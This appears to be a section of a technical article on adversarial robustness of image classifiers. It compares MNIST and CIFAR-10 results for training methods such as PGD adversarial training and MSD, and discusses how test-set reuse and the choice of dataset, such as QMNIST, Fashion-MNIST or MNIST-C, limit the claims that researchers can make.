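The gap between classes is also a poor guide to the best training budget. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), which studies image corruptions rather than attacks, found that the best budget was about twice the value implied by the gap for artificial two-dimensional data, but less than a fifth of it for CIFAR-10.

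### Results that changed on CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues used the same training method on both datasets, with very different results:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity budget | 0.3 | 8/255 (0.031) |
| Ordinary training, unaltered images | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Adversarial training, unaltered images | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Adversarial training, under PGD | 89.3% | 45.8% |

Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.4 points on MNIST and 7.9 points on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network also had about half the robust accuracy of the MNIST network, even though its perturbation budget was almost ten times smaller. The MNIST result alone would have given a far too optimistic picture of the method.

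The title of Schmidt and colleagues' paper, *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, suggests one reason why robustness on MNIST may not carry over to other data. Tramèr and Boneh's jointly trained CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but the better of the two was only 61.1% accurate on test images under attacks in two norms. Yang and colleagues also found large gaps between training and test accuracy for the three most robust methods they examined. A training set large enough for robust digit classification may therefore be too small for photographs.

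A preliminary version of Schott and colleagues' ABS classified only 54% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. They write that ABS in its simple form, with one generative model per class, does not scale efficiently to more classes or more complex data. Better generative models might help, but ABS's robustness on MNIST is little evidence of robustness on photographs while its accuracy on unaltered ones is so low.

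*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* compares six training methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It reports union robust accuracy under L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks, with respective budgets of 0.3, 2 and 10 on MNIST and 0.03, 0.5 and 12 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 3.7% | 15.6% |
| L2 only | 0.4% | 27.5% |
| L1 only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
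| MAX | 42.1% | 34.9% |
| AVG | 34.9% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 58.4% | 47.0% |

MAX beats AVG by 7 points on MNIST but loses to it by almost 6 on CIFAR-10. When Tramèr and Boneh tested their own versions of these two strategies, MAX led on both datasets, by 2.5 points on MNIST and by 1.7 on CIFAR-10, where they tested only L-infinity and L1. They used 1,000 test images, so leads that small could be due to chance. The reversal may therefore reflect how unreliably MAX and AVG train, as well as the difference between digits and photographs.

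Some failures on MNIST are milder on CIFAR-10. The MNIST network trained only against L-infinity attacks kept 13.6% accuracy under L2 attacks. The equivalent CIFAR-10 network kept 57.3%, more than the 50.7% it kept under L-infinity attacks. The relatively smaller L2 budget on CIFAR-10 explains part of this difference, and the threshold filters that MNIST networks learn probably explain some of the rest. Joint training against several attack types also came closer on CIFAR-10 to matching networks trained against a single type. Tramèr and Boneh's best jointly trained network was 5 points below the weaker of two such networks on CIFAR-10, compared with 19 points below the weakest of three on MNIST.

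Training against L1 attacks gave 70.0% accuracy under L1 attacks on MNIST but only 7.9% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 network seemed reasonably robust under L1 PGD, but attacks that use only the predicted label showed that it wasn't.

Other findings held on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. MSD had the highest union accuracy on each, although its lead over the next-best method fell from 16 points on MNIST to 6 on CIFAR-10. Training on FGSM images with a large budget failed against PGD on both datasets. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way had 95.1% accuracy under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. Combining rotations and shifts with L-infinity changes did more damage than either alone on both datasets, but the drop in accuracy was larger on MNIST (21 points) than on CIFAR-10 (10 points).

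### Reasons to keep using MNIST

Experiments on MNIST take little compute, so a researcher can run many attacks with many restarts and train many networks. Tjeng and colleagues showed that exact verification is also feasible for suitable small networks. A researcher can then compare an attack's result with the network's true robust accuracy, which is rarely possible for large networks that classify photographs.

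Small networks are also easier to inspect. Mądry and colleagues could look at most of the weights in their MNIST network, which is how they found the threshold filters. They also found that the last layer's constant terms, which raise or lower each digit's score regardless of the image, were far from uniform. The pattern was very similar in two networks trained from different starting weights. They suggest this is probably because some digits are easier to attack and the network learns to predict them less readily.

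A failure on a dataset as easy as MNIST is informative. Tramèr and Boneh concede that some L-infinity attacks are easy to defend against on MNIST, but found that the simple threshold defence becomes a disadvantage when a network must also resist L1 and L2 attacks. They conclude that MNIST "should not be abandoned as a benchmark just yet".

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues accepted that MNIST can be a poor choice for studying adversarial examples, but wrote that they used it because it was the only vision task with models robust to norm-bounded changes of non-negligible size. They needed such models to study classifiers that ignore changes large enough to turn one digit into another.

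Whether the claim still holds depends on what size of change counts as non-negligible. If 8/255 is large enough, the claim was already doubtful in 2020, when MSD kept 48.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at nearly that budget. But a CIFAR-10 budget would have to be about 22/255 to cover the same share of the gap between classes as 0.3 does on MNIST. Scionis and colleagues still used 8/255 as their reference budget for CIFAR-10 in 2026, as Mądry and colleagues did in 2017. Better scores at that budget would not show whether networks for photographs can withstand changes that are as large relative to the gap between classes as those on MNIST.

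### What a failure or a success can establish

One clear failure on MNIST refutes a general claim that includes MNIST, even without an experiment on photographs. For example, Tramèr and Boneh's jointly trained digit networks disproved some researchers' belief that training against a strong gradient attack such as PGD prevents gradient masking. The Madry model's 0% accuracy against changes to 12 pixels refutes any claim that L-infinity training makes networks robust in general.

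A method that fails on MNIST may still work on other data. Tramèr and Boneh wrote that poor results on such a simple dataset raise questions about whether current defences can scale to harder tasks. That concern is reasonable, but their own joint training came closer to the specialists on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. A failed training run is also weaker evidence than an adversarial example. Sharma and Chen failed to train a network at a budget of 0.4, but that did not mean that nobody could.

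A method's success on MNIST directly supports only claims about MNIST, because the method may depend on near-binary pixels, a black background or centred digits. But a success can refute a claim that something is impossible. For example, the certified accuracy of 94% on MNIST disproves the claim that no neural network can provably resist L-infinity changes of 0.3 on any image dataset.

### Reusing the same test digits

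Most MNIST papers use the same 10,000 test digits, and many robustness papers use only the first 1,000. If researchers try several versions of a defence on these digits and publish the best score, part of that score is luck.

Suppose ten versions all have a true robust accuracy of 58%. On 1,000 digits, each measured score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten scores will be about 2.4 points too high on average, and the best of a hundred about 3.9 points too high. With all 10,000 digits, the excess falls to about 0.8 points for ten versions and 1.2 for a hundred. In practice the excess is usually smaller, because different versions tend to fail on the same digits.

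Yadav and Bottou's network had an ordinary error rate about a quarter of a percentage point higher on the 50,000 unused test digits they reconstructed than on the standard test set. The difference could be larger for robust accuracy, since a score near 50% varies more from sample to sample than an error rate of about 1%.

Tuning an attack on the test digits cannot invalidate its successes on them, because an adversarial example is genuine no matter how many settings the attacker tried before finding it. But if the attacker chose the settings because they worked well on those digits, the attack may succeed slightly less often on new ones.

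### Datasets that can replace or supplement MNIST

QMNIST includes the 50,000 test digits left out of MNIST, so researchers can use it to check directly whether a chosen defence just got lucky on the MNIST test set. They can fix the network and the attacks, then run both once on the new digits. At 88% robust accuracy, the margin of error on 50,000 digits is about 0.3 points. However, QMNIST digits come from the same collection as MNIST and have the same black background and near-binary pixels, so this check doesn't show whether a defence depends on these features.

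The Japanese characters of KMNIST can show whether a method depends on the shapes of the ten digits. They are less useful for checking whether the method depends on pixel values, because they are also white strokes on a black background.

Fashion-MNIST is a harder test because its pictures of clothing contain more grey. The same network can usually process both datasets, but the standard MNIST budgets may be too large for Fashion-MNIST. Half the smallest distance between Fashion-MNIST images of different classes is 0.18 in L-infinity and 1.0 in L2, while the standard MNIST budgets are 0.3 and 1.5 or 2. These limits come from the closest pairs, and most images may be much further apart. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* found adversarial training effective on Fashion-MNIST at an L-infinity budget of 0.3.

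Testing on several datasets can also show where a finding does not hold. Yadav and colleagues compared classifiers on 388 Fashion-MNIST images that all of them classified correctly. For the typical image, fooling a kernel machine that had no adversarial training took a larger L-infinity change than fooling either of two networks adversarially trained at 8/255. But they report that kernel machines did not match adversarially trained networks on every dataset or at every training budget.

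MNIST-C consists of MNIST digits with ordinary image damage such as noise and blur. It tests a different kind of robustness, because no attacker chooses the damage to fool a particular classifier. Tramèr and Boneh note that earlier work on such damage found no classifier that was best against every type, much as different classifiers do best under different norms. CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent dataset for photographs.

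### Choosing datasets to fit the claim

Broader claims about robustness require tests on more datasets. Each dataset also needs its own perturbation budget, ideally one small enough that people would still give the perturbed image the same label.

| Claim | Data needed besides the standard MNIST test set |
|---|---|
| A network withstands certain attacks on MNIST digits | None, or QMNIST's extra digits if researchers chose the network from many versions |
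| A general statement about robustness is false | None, if MNIST provides a clear counterexample |
| A defence does not rely on near-binary pixels | Fashion-MNIST or smoothed MNIST |
| A defence works on other handwritten characters | KMNIST |
| A training method makes image classifiers robust | CIFAR-10 and a set of larger photographs, such as ImageNet |
| One training method is generally better than another | At least CIFAR-10, with several training runs per dataset |
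| An attack is generally stronger than earlier ones | Defended classifiers for photographs, alongside digit classifiers with and without gradient masking |
| A classifier tolerates ordinary image damage | MNIST-C for digits, CIFAR-10-C for photographs |
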